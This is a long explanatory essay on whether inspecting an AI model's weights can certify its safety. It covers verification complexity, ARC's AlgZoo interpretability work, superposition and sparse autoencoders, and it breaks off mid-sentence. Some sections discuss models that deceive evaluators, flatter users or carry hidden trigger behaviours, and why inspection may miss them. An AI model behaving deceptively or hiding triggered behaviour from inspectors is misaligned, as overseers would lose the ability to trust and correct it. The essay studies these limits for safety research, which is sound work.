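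$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$
$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(1 - (1-x_1) - (1-x_2) - x_3) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1)$$
$$h_3 = \text{ReLU}(1 - (1-x_1) - x_2 - (1-x_3)) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1)$$

If at least one literal in a clause is true, the sum is 1 or more and the neuron outputs 0; if all three are false, it outputs 1. The network's output, $h_1 + h_2 + h_3$, is therefore the number of clauses that fail. The input (1, 1, 0) gives 1, because only the second clause fails. The input (0, 1, 0) gives 0, so it makes the whole formula true.

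Deciding whether this network can output 0 is the same problem as deciding whether the formula can be true. With three variables, there are only eight inputs to try. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 400 clause neurons and $2^{100}$ inputs. Trying them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. Software for solving such formulas can usually settle one of this size in under a second, because it rules out large groups of inputs at once. So a huge number of inputs doesn't by itself make a network uncheckable. But nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, and a checker that was fast and correct on every network would be such a method.

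### What happens with transformers

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the corresponding problem for transformer encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole input and the result is a single number. The problem is to determine whether any input makes that number 1. They chose it because more complicated verification tasks usually contain it. For example, verifying that a network accepts only correctly formatted messages requires showing that it accepts no incorrectly formatted ones.

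They proved the problem undecidable for idealised encoders, which accept inputs of any length and calculate with numbers of any size. The proof uses a tiling puzzle. A player has some types of tile and rules about which types can be neighbours, and must lay out a triangle, of any size, that begins with one given tile and ends with another. No procedure can tell, for every set of rules, whether a solution exists. But for any set of rules there is a four-layer encoder that reads a text as a list of tiles, works out each tile's row and column, attends to the neighbouring tiles, and outputs 1 if the whole layout follows the rules. A procedure that could tell whether any such encoder ever outputs 1 could therefore tell whether any such puzzle has a solution, so no such procedure exists.

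This doesn't refute step 2, which assumes a limited input length. Sälzer and colleagues proved that with such a limit the problem is decidable for every class of transformer that a computer can run. For classes that include their idealised encoders, it is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, as a row of tally marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary. Complexity theory measures difficulty against the length of the question, and a limit of one million takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits, so the same amount of work looks exponentially worse in binary. The unary version is probably the better comparison for a real model, because running a model on a million tokens takes at least a million steps anyway.

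Finite precision has a similar effect to a length limit. If every number in the network has a fixed number of bits and the position encoding repeats, then one can cut parts out of a very long text without changing the result. So if any text gives the output 1, one of at most exponential length does too. The problem is therefore decidable without any limit on the input, because a procedure only has to check texts up to that length. However, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard when the network can use any position encoding that fits into the fixed number of bits.

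These hardness proofs use a simplified attention that goes only to the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models use softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) closes part of this gap for unlimited lengths by proving the problem undecidable for softmax transformers with just two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a network can test equations about how often different tokens occur. For example, it might accept a text with $x$ copies of "a" and $y$ copies of "b" only if $x^2 = 2y^2 + 1$, which holds for three copies of "a" and two of "b". No procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so none can tell, for every network of this kind, whether it accepts any text at all.

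### Small transformers with enormous tables

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows an even higher level of difficulty for transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position. Determining whether such a network accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is determining whether two of them accept the same texts. The hardness holds even when all numbers have fixed precision.

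The difficulty comes from how much a small transformer can express. One of their examples accepts only texts that count upwards in binary:

$$0000\,a_1\,\#\;0001\,a_2\,\#\;0010\,a_3\,\#\;\cdots\;1111\,a_{16}\,\#$$

At every # sign, the network uses attention to find the previous # and checks that the counter has increased by one. The text must have 16 blocks with a four-bit counter and over a million with a 20-bit counter, although the network becomes only slightly larger.

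Bergsträßer and colleagues then stack such texts as the rows of a grid. Each row contains a number with $2^n$ binary digits, and the rows count through every value such a number can take. The shortest text that the network accepts therefore has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols, which is about $10^{308}$ for $n = 10$. The network's size grows only polynomially with $n$.

If a finite automaton accepts at least one text, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, because it still accepts a text after one cuts out any part that leads back to an earlier state. An automaton for the same texts therefore needs about $2^{2^n}$ states, so transformers can be doubly exponentially smaller than equivalent automata. Questions that are easy to answer given an automaton become very hard given the equivalent transformer.

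A text of $10^{308}$ symbols doesn't fit into any context window. The EXPSPACE result applies to networks that can read texts of any length, so it doesn't show that a model with a fixed window is this hard to check. It does undermine one way of avoiding enumeration, converting the network into an automaton and analysing that instead. These fixed-precision transformers can always be converted, but the automaton can be too large to write down.

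### When a certificate would have to be very long

Feng and Stiller studied a model with a limited prompt length, counting the disclosure of a secret as a violation. Deciding whether some prompt causes a violation is NP-complete, and certifying that no prompt does is co-NP-complete. Their proof uses a small circuit that prints the secret exactly when the prompt gives values that make a given formula true.

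This also affects step 4 of the argument, because a certificate is checkable evidence. If a model can disclose its secret, the prompt that triggers the disclosure is short evidence of it. Feng and Stiller proved that no scheme, whatever format its proofs take, can supply short, quickly checkable evidence for every model that never discloses its secret, unless NP equals co-NP, which most theorists doubt. Particular models may still have short certificates. If a filter replaces any reply that contains the secret, a proof that the filter works is enough.

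Random sampling makes exact answers even harder to compute. Dullien measured risk as the total probability of all undesirable replies. Feng and Stiller showed that even for one known prompt, computing such a total exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic formula. This is hard because each sampled token becomes part of the next input, so the number of possible replies multiplies with every step. If the model makes only one random choice, at the end, from a table of probabilities it has already computed, an auditor can add up the relevant entries. For longer replies, the auditor can estimate the total by running the model many times, which works well unless the true value is very close to the permitted limit. But that estimate applies only to the prompt tested, and the certificate has to cover every prompt.

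Some networks do have a structure that makes a complete check easy. Feng and Stiller describe a simple model with one attention layer, in which the secret comes out if

$$\beta + \frac{\sum_i a_i(x_i)}{\sum_i b_i(x_i)} > 0.$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $b_i$ is the positive attention weight it receives, $a_i$ is that weight multiplied by the token's value, and $\beta$ is a constant. Multiplying by the denominator gives

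$$\sum_i \big(a_i(x_i) + \beta\, b_i(x_i)\big) > 0.$$

Each position now contributes separately, so the checker can pick the worst token for each position and add up the results. If a prompt has 1,000 positions with two possible tokens each, there are $2^{1000}$ possible prompts, but the checker computes only 2,000 terms.

The method still works if earlier layers combine information from a few nearby tokens. It fails when two layers in a row can attend to the whole prompt, even if each layer performs only one attention operation. Certification is then co-NP-complete, because a token's contribution depends on all the other tokens. Current language models have dozens of layers, and many of those layers can attend to distant text.

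### Whether this matters for one particular model

These theorems may not rule out certifying one particular model, because they concern whole families of networks and establish only that any fast method fails on some members. The proofs also use artificial networks that check tilings or count to $2^{1024}$, which nobody trains a chatbot to do. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce such compact transformers. They suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode large counters and are therefore easier to verify.

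A growth rate is also an unreliable guide to how hard a problem is at one particular size. Aaronson gives the example of an exponential algorithm that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps, which in practice would be much faster than a polynomial one that takes $n^{10000}$.

Feng and Stiller give a partial answer by constructing a single transformer, with fixed weights, that is still hard to check. Its prompt begins with a logic formula and ends with values for the formula's variables. The transformer writes out its calculation token by token and discloses a secret if the values make the formula true. Certifying that no ending of the prompt produces the secret therefore requires showing that no values make the formula true. This problem is co-NP-complete even though the weights are fixed, because the formula can vary. The transformer is still idealised, since it was designed by hand and its numerical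 precision increases with the length of the text.

I think the answer extends informally to current chat models, which can follow instructions to check a short formula. Suppose an operator puts a formula in the system prompt and tells the model to print a password if the user supplies values that satisfy it. If the model follows the instructions reliably, certifying that no user can obtain the password also establishes that the formula has no solution. No method of inspecting the weights can certify this quickly for every formula unless it also solves 3-SAT quickly.

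Few operators would write such a prompt, so the objection is still largely right about ordinary uses. The theorems also don't rule out a short proof of a given property for a given model, or a verifier that sometimes answers "unknown". But anyone who claims that a model is checkable needs a method that works on that model, and the model's finiteness doesn't provide one.

### What changed in October 2026

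Many results about hard problems assume more than that P and NP differ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c > 0$ and $n$ variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an AI-generated algorithm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For clauses of any fixed length, a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses takes time

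$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The $O$ stands for constants that don't depend on $n$ or $m$. As $n$ increases, the exponent grows a little more slowly than $n$, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies' algorithms can also count a formula's solutions, and both results have computer-checked proofs.

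Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have now lost their support. For example, Feng and Stiller give a fast method for networks that combine nearby tokens, but it becomes exponentially slower as the number of those tokens grows. They used the hypothesis to argue that no method could do substantially better. As Fortnow points out, refuting an assumption doesn't refute everything derived from it, so their claim may still be true, but it now needs another proof.

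The NP-completeness and co-NP-completeness results don't depend on the hypothesis. The new running time is still far above any polynomial, and P versus NP remains open. The NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE results hold whether or not P equals NP. Fortnow mentions that the discovery makes it slightly faster to simulate the guess-and-check computations that define classes such as NEXPTIME, but the time for NEXPTIME problems in general remains doubly exponential.

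In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a later post on the same blog, Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the standard method in today's 3-SAT software. The algorithm would not help with GPT-2 either. A formula that expresses a question about the model needs variables for the intermediate results of the forward pass as well as for the prompt. Even the smallest GPT-2 performs about $10^{11}$ multiplications on a full window. With one variable for each, the fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is still about 0.86 (using base-2 logarithms). Leaving aside the constant in the exponent, the new algorithm's time bound is therefore around $2^{86{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ steps, while trying every full-length prompt takes only about $2^{16{,}000}$ forward passes.

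## Having the weights and understanding them

A checker who can't try every prompt can still work from the weights. According to step 3, they contain everything relevant, and anyone with the file can read every number. People have argued since 2023 about how much this access helps, usually by debating whether a neural network is a "white box".

### The white-box dispute

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay against a moratorium on AI research, the AI researcher Nora Belrose contrasts artificial networks with brains. She calls brains black boxes because nobody can observe most of what happens inside them. Scanners pick up coarse electrical activity and blood flow, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Belrose argues that developers have "full read-write access" to an artificial network and can analyse or change anything in it at essentially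 no cost. She and Quintin Pope repeated the argument later that year in *AI is easy to control*.

Access to the weights matters mainly because it allows gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, which calculates what small change to each weight would lower the error. Belrose considers this almost impossible to trick, because the calculation passes through the whole network. For example, Belrose expects training to make a model less likely to secretly plan to kill its user, because the plan wouldn't help it earn good ratings and gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well.

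Critics reply that a trained network is like a program with billions of unlabelled variables and no documentation. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, imagines a model that reliably answers some prompt with "apple". A satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably find the reason fairly quickly, and Linux programmers can often explain an odd behaviour within minutes. But Byrnes grants that developers can view every weight and run gradient descent, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. Byrnes hopes both sides can accept both facts and stop using the terms "white box" and "black box".

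"Decades" may be too pessimistic. One commenter on Byrnes's post expected a fairly rigorous theory of such questions in less than ten years. Another suggested looking for the training examples that had pushed the model towards "apple", which would not require understanding the mechanism.

Distinguishing between changing a network and understanding it resolves much of the dispute. Breeders changed dogs for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. Gradient descent is far more precise than breeding, but it only finds a small change to the weights that lowers the error on the given examples. If part of a network is inactive on all of those examples, small changes to it don't affect the error, so the gradient there is zero. In that case, Belrose's argument depends entirely on the preference for simple solutions. Sam Marks, another commenter, agrees that access to the internals is an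 advantage we don't have with humans. But Marks worries that human evaluators reward whatever looks good to them, in which case training may produce models that systematically deceive the evaluators.

Belrose's argument is also about control, while a certificate is evidence about a frozen model. A developer can use gradients to improve a model's behaviour without being able to predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. So AI could be easy to control, as Pope and Belrose believe, even if step 3 is wrong.

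### From reading the numbers to full understanding

There are other abilities between reading a model's numbers and understanding it, and people who defend step 3 tend to skip them. Developers can build a model without any of these abilities. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) explains that developers only have to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

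Anyone who can run a second copy of a model can easily predict its outputs, and can estimate how often it does something by trying it on random inputs. Neither requires understanding how the model works. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) gives the example of random mathematics problems from a simple distribution. He can say that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves them at a high rate, but only from having run it, because nobody can derive that rate by analysing the model.

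Explaining a mechanism means identifying the steps that produce a result, and such explanations are often partial. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a September 2023 public debate, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie describes a study of how GPT-2 completes a sentence with "John" or "Mary". The researchers found a group of attention operations that accounts for much of the model's performance on this task. Their description is already huge, and it doesn't explain why the model predicts a person's name at all. Other researchers explain models in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that a person can name. Interpretability research has mostly studied this activity, and Goodfire's *Paper Summary* argues for studying the weights as well, because they perform the computation.

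Full understanding would leave out nothing important. That is hard to use as a standard unless somebody can say when an explanation is finished.

### ARC's definition

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Christiano leads, defines an explanation precisely enough that an attempt can clearly fail. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, treats an explanation of a trained model as a "mechanistic estimate" of its performance, such as its accuracy. An estimate is mechanistic if it is deduced from the model's structure. An estimate made by testing the model on 1,000 inputs and assuming that it does equally well on the rest is not mechanistic.

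In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC illustrates the difference by estimating what share of the numbers below $2^{30}$, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them at random and 520 do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate might start by presuming that even and odd counts are equally common and that the result for one number doesn't help predict the result for another. We then learn only about the 1,000 numbers we checked. They include 20 more with an even count than expected, so the estimate for the whole billion rises from 50% to 50.000002%. If the presumption is wrong, ARC expects to find some structural reason that a better estimate would include. Winer admits that ARC still has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

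One way ARC judges such estimates is to compare them with random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network. Sampling is a poor way to study rare failures. If a model fails once in a billion runs, 10,000 runs will almost certainly show no failures, but a method that uses the weights wouldn't need to observe a failure to estimate how often failures occur.

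ARC's other test is surprise accounting. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so one coin that lands heads carries one bit and ten in a row carry ten. To find the total surprise of an explanation, we add up the surprise of every check that it relies on and whatever is still surprising about the model's accuracy afterwards. Understanding is full if

$$\text{surprise of the checks} + \text{surprise left over} \le \text{bits of optimisation},$$

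where the right-hand side measures how selective training was. If training in effect picked one network out of a million, that is about 20 bits. The reasoning is that training caused the good performance, so a complete explanation shouldn't need more coincidences than training could have produced.

Listing a network's outputs is not a way of understanding it. Someone who checks a table of a million inputs and finds every answer correct knows the network's exact accuracy on those inputs, but may be left with as many as a million correct answers they can't explain. If the network has 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, training can't have stored more than 32,000 bits in them.

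### A network with ten weights

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that ARC trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent most time on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They aren't transformers. They read the numbers $x_0, x_1, \dots$ one at a time and update a short list of hidden values $h$:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t)$$

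The $W$s are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The last table, $W^{oh}$, turns the final hidden values into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

The smallest network that ARC analyses has two hidden values, or neurons, and reads two numbers. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network only has to compare them. After working out how the trained network does this, ARC wrote a perfect version by hand:

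$$W^{hi} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{hh} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{oh} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

When the network receives 3 and then 5, its hidden values are (3, 0) after the first number. After the second, they are ReLU(−3 + 5) and ReLU(3 − 5), or (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. In general, one neuron ends up with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the other with the amount by which the first exceeds the second.

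The trained network is slightly off. Subtracting the first score from the second gives

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1,$$

which should be positive whenever $x_0 > x_1$ and negative whenever $x_1 > x_0$. The coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ are always positive, but their sizes depend on which neurons are active. If we draw all possible inputs as points on a plane, this divides the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin, each with its own coefficients. In four wedges, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger to prove that every answer is right. The line $x_0 = x_1$ runs through the other two, where a perfect network would need $a_0 = a_1$. In the trained network they agree to within about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048.

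So the network's dividing line is tilted away from the correct one by about 1/4,096 of a radian. This leaves two thin slivers of wrong answers, one on each side of the origin, which together take up

$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of the full circle. The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so about one answer in 13,000 is wrong, which is very close to the rate that ARC measured. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

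The surprise comes from these checks:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in $2^{11}$ in each of 2 wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Deriving the general form of $\Delta$ adds no surprise, because that step doesn't depend on the exact weights, and almost no surprise is left over at the end. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. Ten weights of 32 bits each cap the optimisation at 320 bits, but ARC doesn't calculate the actual amount, so the match is a judgement.

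### Why checking region by region fails

ARC calls this analysis "pretty brute force", because it goes through the wedges almost one by one. At each step of the calculation, a neuron is either active or inactive, and every combination that occurs has its own region of inputs and its own coefficients. A network with $d$ neurons that reads $n$ numbers has up to $2^{dn}$ combinations:

| Weights | Neurons × steps | Combinations, at most | Bits in the weights, at 32 each |
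|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 2 | 16 | 320 |
| 32 | 4 × 3 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| 432 | 16 × 10 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 13,824 |

Many combinations never occur, and the smallest network has only six regions, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the calculation. Even at one bit of surprise per region, the explanation for a deep network would total far more bits than its weights. Going through every region would also take much longer than sampling.

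For the 32-weight network, which finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC got around this by using the network's approximate symmetries, which let one calculation cover several regions. ARC derived two estimates of the accuracy that need different amounts of computing, and found that it could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. It believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. The analysis again helped ARC build a better version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

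### The network with 432 weights

The next network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for small groups of neurons that work almost independently of the rest. Neurons 2 and 4 form such a group:

$$\text{neuron 2} \leftarrow \text{neuron 2} + \text{neuron 4}$$
$$\text{neuron 4} \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(x - \text{neuron 2} - \text{neuron 4})$$

Suppose the list begins 3, 1, 5. After the 3, neuron 2 holds 0 and neuron 4 holds 3. After the 1, they hold 3 and 0. After the 5, they hold 3 and 2. Neuron 2 stores the largest number up to the previous step, and neuron 4 stores how much the latest number has raised it, so their sum is always the largest number so far. (If every number is negative, the sum is zero.)

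Three other neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the difference between the maximum and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same with a maximum that leaves out one recent number. This helps to find the second-largest number, because leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC extended the idea to its own 22-neuron network, which computes all ten of these maxima and is 99% accurate.

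The analysis of the trained network didn't get much further. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its own version. The descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and the errors are larger for the more complicated neurons. As a result, ARC can explain part of the mechanism but can't derive the network's 95.3% accuracy from it. It has posed an open challenge to estimate the accuracy from the weights at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computing.

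ARC therefore has a short description of the task and its own program that does the task better than the trained network, but it still doesn't understand how the network does it. A language model's weights are at least as available as these 432 numbers, but there are billions of times as many of them.

### Progress since January 2026

Readers who took up the challenge have found more of the structure. For example, the values of some neurons depend in a regular way on the two largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest one appeared. But they found this largely by watching the network run, while ARC's standard requires deriving it from the weights.

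A commenter under Christiano's post reports a complete account of the 432-weight network, in an AI-written summary of a private repository. According to the summary, the network fails only when two numbers of neighbouring rank are too close together. The summary gives the accuracy as 0.953019, which exactly matches the result of random sampling. This is suspicious, because even a sample of a million random inputs would typically be off by about 0.0002. The calculation may therefore have relied on classifying the same sampled inputs instead of deriving the accuracy independently. Earlier in the discussion, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone" for ARC and that no existing approach to interpretability could handle them.

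ARC has made more progress with untrained networks, whose weights are random. Winer describes a method that calculates statistics such as the mean and variance for each layer from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. On average over random weights, it estimates the mean output more efficiently than sampling. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd started a contest to improve on such methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by a participant, the networks in the first phase have 32 layers of 256 neurons, or about two million weights each.

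Two million random weights are easier to deal with than 432 trained ones. A few statistics describe a layer of random weights well, because the weights have no learned pattern that would push many neurons in the same direction. Training creates such patterns, and a certificate for a real model has to account for them. Winer writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand" and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

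Winer also gives a reason why the finished weights may not be enough to understand a network, even in principle. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs, is possible. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody with a realistic amount of computing can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Someone could scramble a neural network this way, and an inspector with every weight could then learn little more than by running it. Ordinary training doesn't scramble networks on purpose, so this is a worst case. ARC nevertheless plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. If that proves necessary, an auditor with only the weights will lack information that the developer could have recorded during training.

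### Whether safety needs this much

ARC's standard may be stricter than safety requires. An engineer doesn't have to explain every vibration of a bridge to show that it will stand, and a certificate might need only a rough bound on one kind of behaviour. Proofs based on partial explanations already exist for some small networks. ARC now puts more effort into matching sampling than into full understanding, partly because even limited success could help estimate the probability of rare failures.

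This is a fair objection to demanding full understanding for every certificate, but a partial explanation helps only if something also limits what the unexplained part can do. An engineer has a theory of how loads combine and can add a safety margin. In the 432-weight network, ARC can describe five neurons, but the other eleven can change the answer, and ARC has no useful bound on how often they do. Christiano adds that if we don't know why a network works, we also don't know which changes in its inputs might make it stop working. Anyone who relies on a partial explanation therefore has to name the property they want to certify and show that the rest of the network can't violate it.

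ARC's standard is looser than the ordinary meaning of "understanding" in that no human has to be able to read the explanation. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked what such an explanation would look like for a chess program. Christiano replied that it would never yield the statement that the program isn't trying to win, but it should give a lower probability of winning in games where the program isn't trying, with less computation than playing many games. A certificate could use that probability, but it wouldn't explain why a model said "apple".

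### Whether large networks are simpler than they look

Lucius Bushnaq, Segerie's opponent in the 2023 debate, thinks large networks must have a much simpler description than their weights, because a function that keeps working outside its training data has to be simple in some sense. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and does well on new text, whereas a polynomial with as many coefficients could fit its training data perfectly and would then fail on almost anything new. He argues that people miss this simplicity because they look at individual neurons, which is like asking which transistors in a laptop belong to the web browser. With the right mapping, the computation might separate into parts that people can study one at a time. They would know they had succeeded when they could write a decent language model as an ordinary program, without training.

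Segerie replies that some knowledge may have no short description. Chess players memorise endgames, for example, and people have never managed to define everyday concepts exactly. Bushnaq accepts that models memorise facts but compares those facts to data on a hard disk, which one can set aside while studying the program.

The argument from generalisation is weaker for current language models than for the networks Bushnaq applies it to, which have more weights than training examples, so that good performance on new data is surprising. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about twenty training tokens for every weight, so its success on new text doesn't by itself imply a description shorter than its weights. Bushnaq also relies on the fact that many settings of the weights compute the same function. ARC used this fact on the ten-weight network. Doubling a neuron's value and halving every weight applied to it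 doesn't change the network's output, so ARC could rescale the two neurons until two of the ten weights were 1 and −1, but the other eight remained.

A short description may also exist without explaining anything. As Winer points out, the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to determine everything about AlphaZero, a game-playing network. Someone who ran this short program would get AlphaZero's weights but still not know why it makes a particular move. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. Bushnaq may well be right that a simpler structure exists, but step 3 requires a method for finding it.

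### Whether AI can do the work

AI systems already do some of this research. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (2026) describes a contest entry for which James Henry directed the project while the AI model Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the report. Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work. AI systems also found the new algorithms for 3-SAT, so they may come to understand the 432-weight network even though people have not. ARC's challenge suits AI systems well because anyone can score a proposed method. The scorer adds noise to the network's weights to create many variants and compares the method's errors with those of sampling.

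Progress on some of the remaining problems is harder to measure. ARC has no general way to describe the structure that training creates, and Christiano warns that AI systems may keep producing "slop" on conceptual research. ARC hopes that gradient descent can find explanations in addition to networks, once researchers know how to set up the search. This depends on explanations not being much harder to find than the networks themselves, which Christiano thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out within six to twelve months.

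## Whether inspection can show that a behaviour is absent

One example is enough to show that a model can do something, but an auditor has to cover every input to show that it never does. According to step 3, an inspector can examine everything that determines the model's behaviour. But an inspector who finds nothing dangerous can conclude that nothing dangerous is there only if the inspection would have found any danger that was present.

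Inspection may still have an advantage over testing when a model has a hidden trigger, a rare input that switches on behaviour the model otherwise does not show. Testing reveals that behaviour only if a tester happens to try the trigger, but the weights that respond to it are always in the file.

### Listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests working towards a list of all a model's features, with the aim of being confident that the model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Someone with a complete list could make statements about every feature, as a claim of absence requires. The list might also expose dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

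They don't expect the list to be free of unpleasant entries, because a model that can follow a crime novel needs some way to represent deception. The claim to check would be narrower, for example that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that do a particular job.

If every neuron stood for one feature, listing the features would be easy. Superposition prevents this, and Elhage and colleagues showed how it arises in a tiny network that squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then tries to recover it:

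$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. In one experiment, the network had five features and two numbers to store them in. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. One active feature then looks like slight activity in others, but a negative $b$ and the ReLU can remove small amounts of this interference. Many things people write about come up rarely, so language models could benefit a lot from overlapping features in this way.

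The plan works only if the model's computation breaks down into features, each feature corresponds to a direction, and researchers find every direction. Elhage and colleagues present the first two conditions as hypotheses, and they consider three working definitions of a feature without committing to any. They also warn that safety claims need an account of the model that holds for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data, and that a description of the model on a narrow range of text is unlikely to provide one.

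### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers now usually look for features with a replacement network, a more readable network trained to imitate part of a model. One common type is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the vector $h$ at some layer, expands it into a much longer list of feature values, and rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$\text{SAE}(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx h$$

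The function $\phi$ sets most feature values to zero, and the features with nonzero values are called active. In the sixth layer of GPT-2, one such network expands 768 numbers into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active on a typical word.

A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It takes the input $h'$ of a feed-forward layer and imitates that layer's output:

$$\text{TC}(h') = W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h' + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \text{MLP}(h')$$

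A sparse autoencoder describes what the model represents at one point, and a transcoder describes one step of its computation, the feed-forward layer (usually called the MLP). In both cases, another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

However, a complete list of features may not exist. Suppose a model represents a date by combining one of 12 months with one of 31 days. That makes 43 features, but a wide enough autoencoder could learn a separate feature for each of the 366 possible dates. Both lists reconstruct the model's vectors, and it isn't clear which is complete. An even wider autoencoder could give every training text its own feature, which would explain nothing.

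Other parts of a computation may not correspond to anything in the text. A program might count how many times it has repeated a step, and nobody could work out what the counter means from the inputs that activate it. A behaviour may also have no feature of its own. A model could flatter its users because thousands of weights each push its answers slightly in that direction, and an inspector looking for a flattery feature would find none.

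Some evidence supports these worries. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same model and the same data learn different features. It also cites work by Heap and colleagues, in which features from randomly initialised and trained models scored about equally well on automated tests of interpretability. So a sensible label is weak evidence that a feature plays a real part in the computation. Researchers can still use a single feature to expose a problem even if the list of features is incomplete, but a claim that a problem is absent depends on the features that the list leaves out.

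### Rewording a sentence

Even a good list is useful only if the replacement network is faithful, meaning it matches what the model computes. Researchers mostly check this on ordinary text, but Ladner and Althoff checked what happens when someone tries to make the match fail.

They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles and picked one word in each, preferring words with many meanings. They reworded the text before that word in three ways. The mildest replaced one word with a synonym, the next replaced all the content words with synonyms, and the last used a language model to rewrite the sentence. For every version, they recorded the model's internal vector at the chosen word. The smallest and largest values of each number in the vector define a box that contains the vectors of all the versions. They searched this box for the point at which the 20 most active features differed most from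 those of the original sentence.

They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. An index of 0.54 means that the lists share about 14 of their 20 features, and 0.13 means four or five. Averaged over layers, the lowest overlaps that the search found were:

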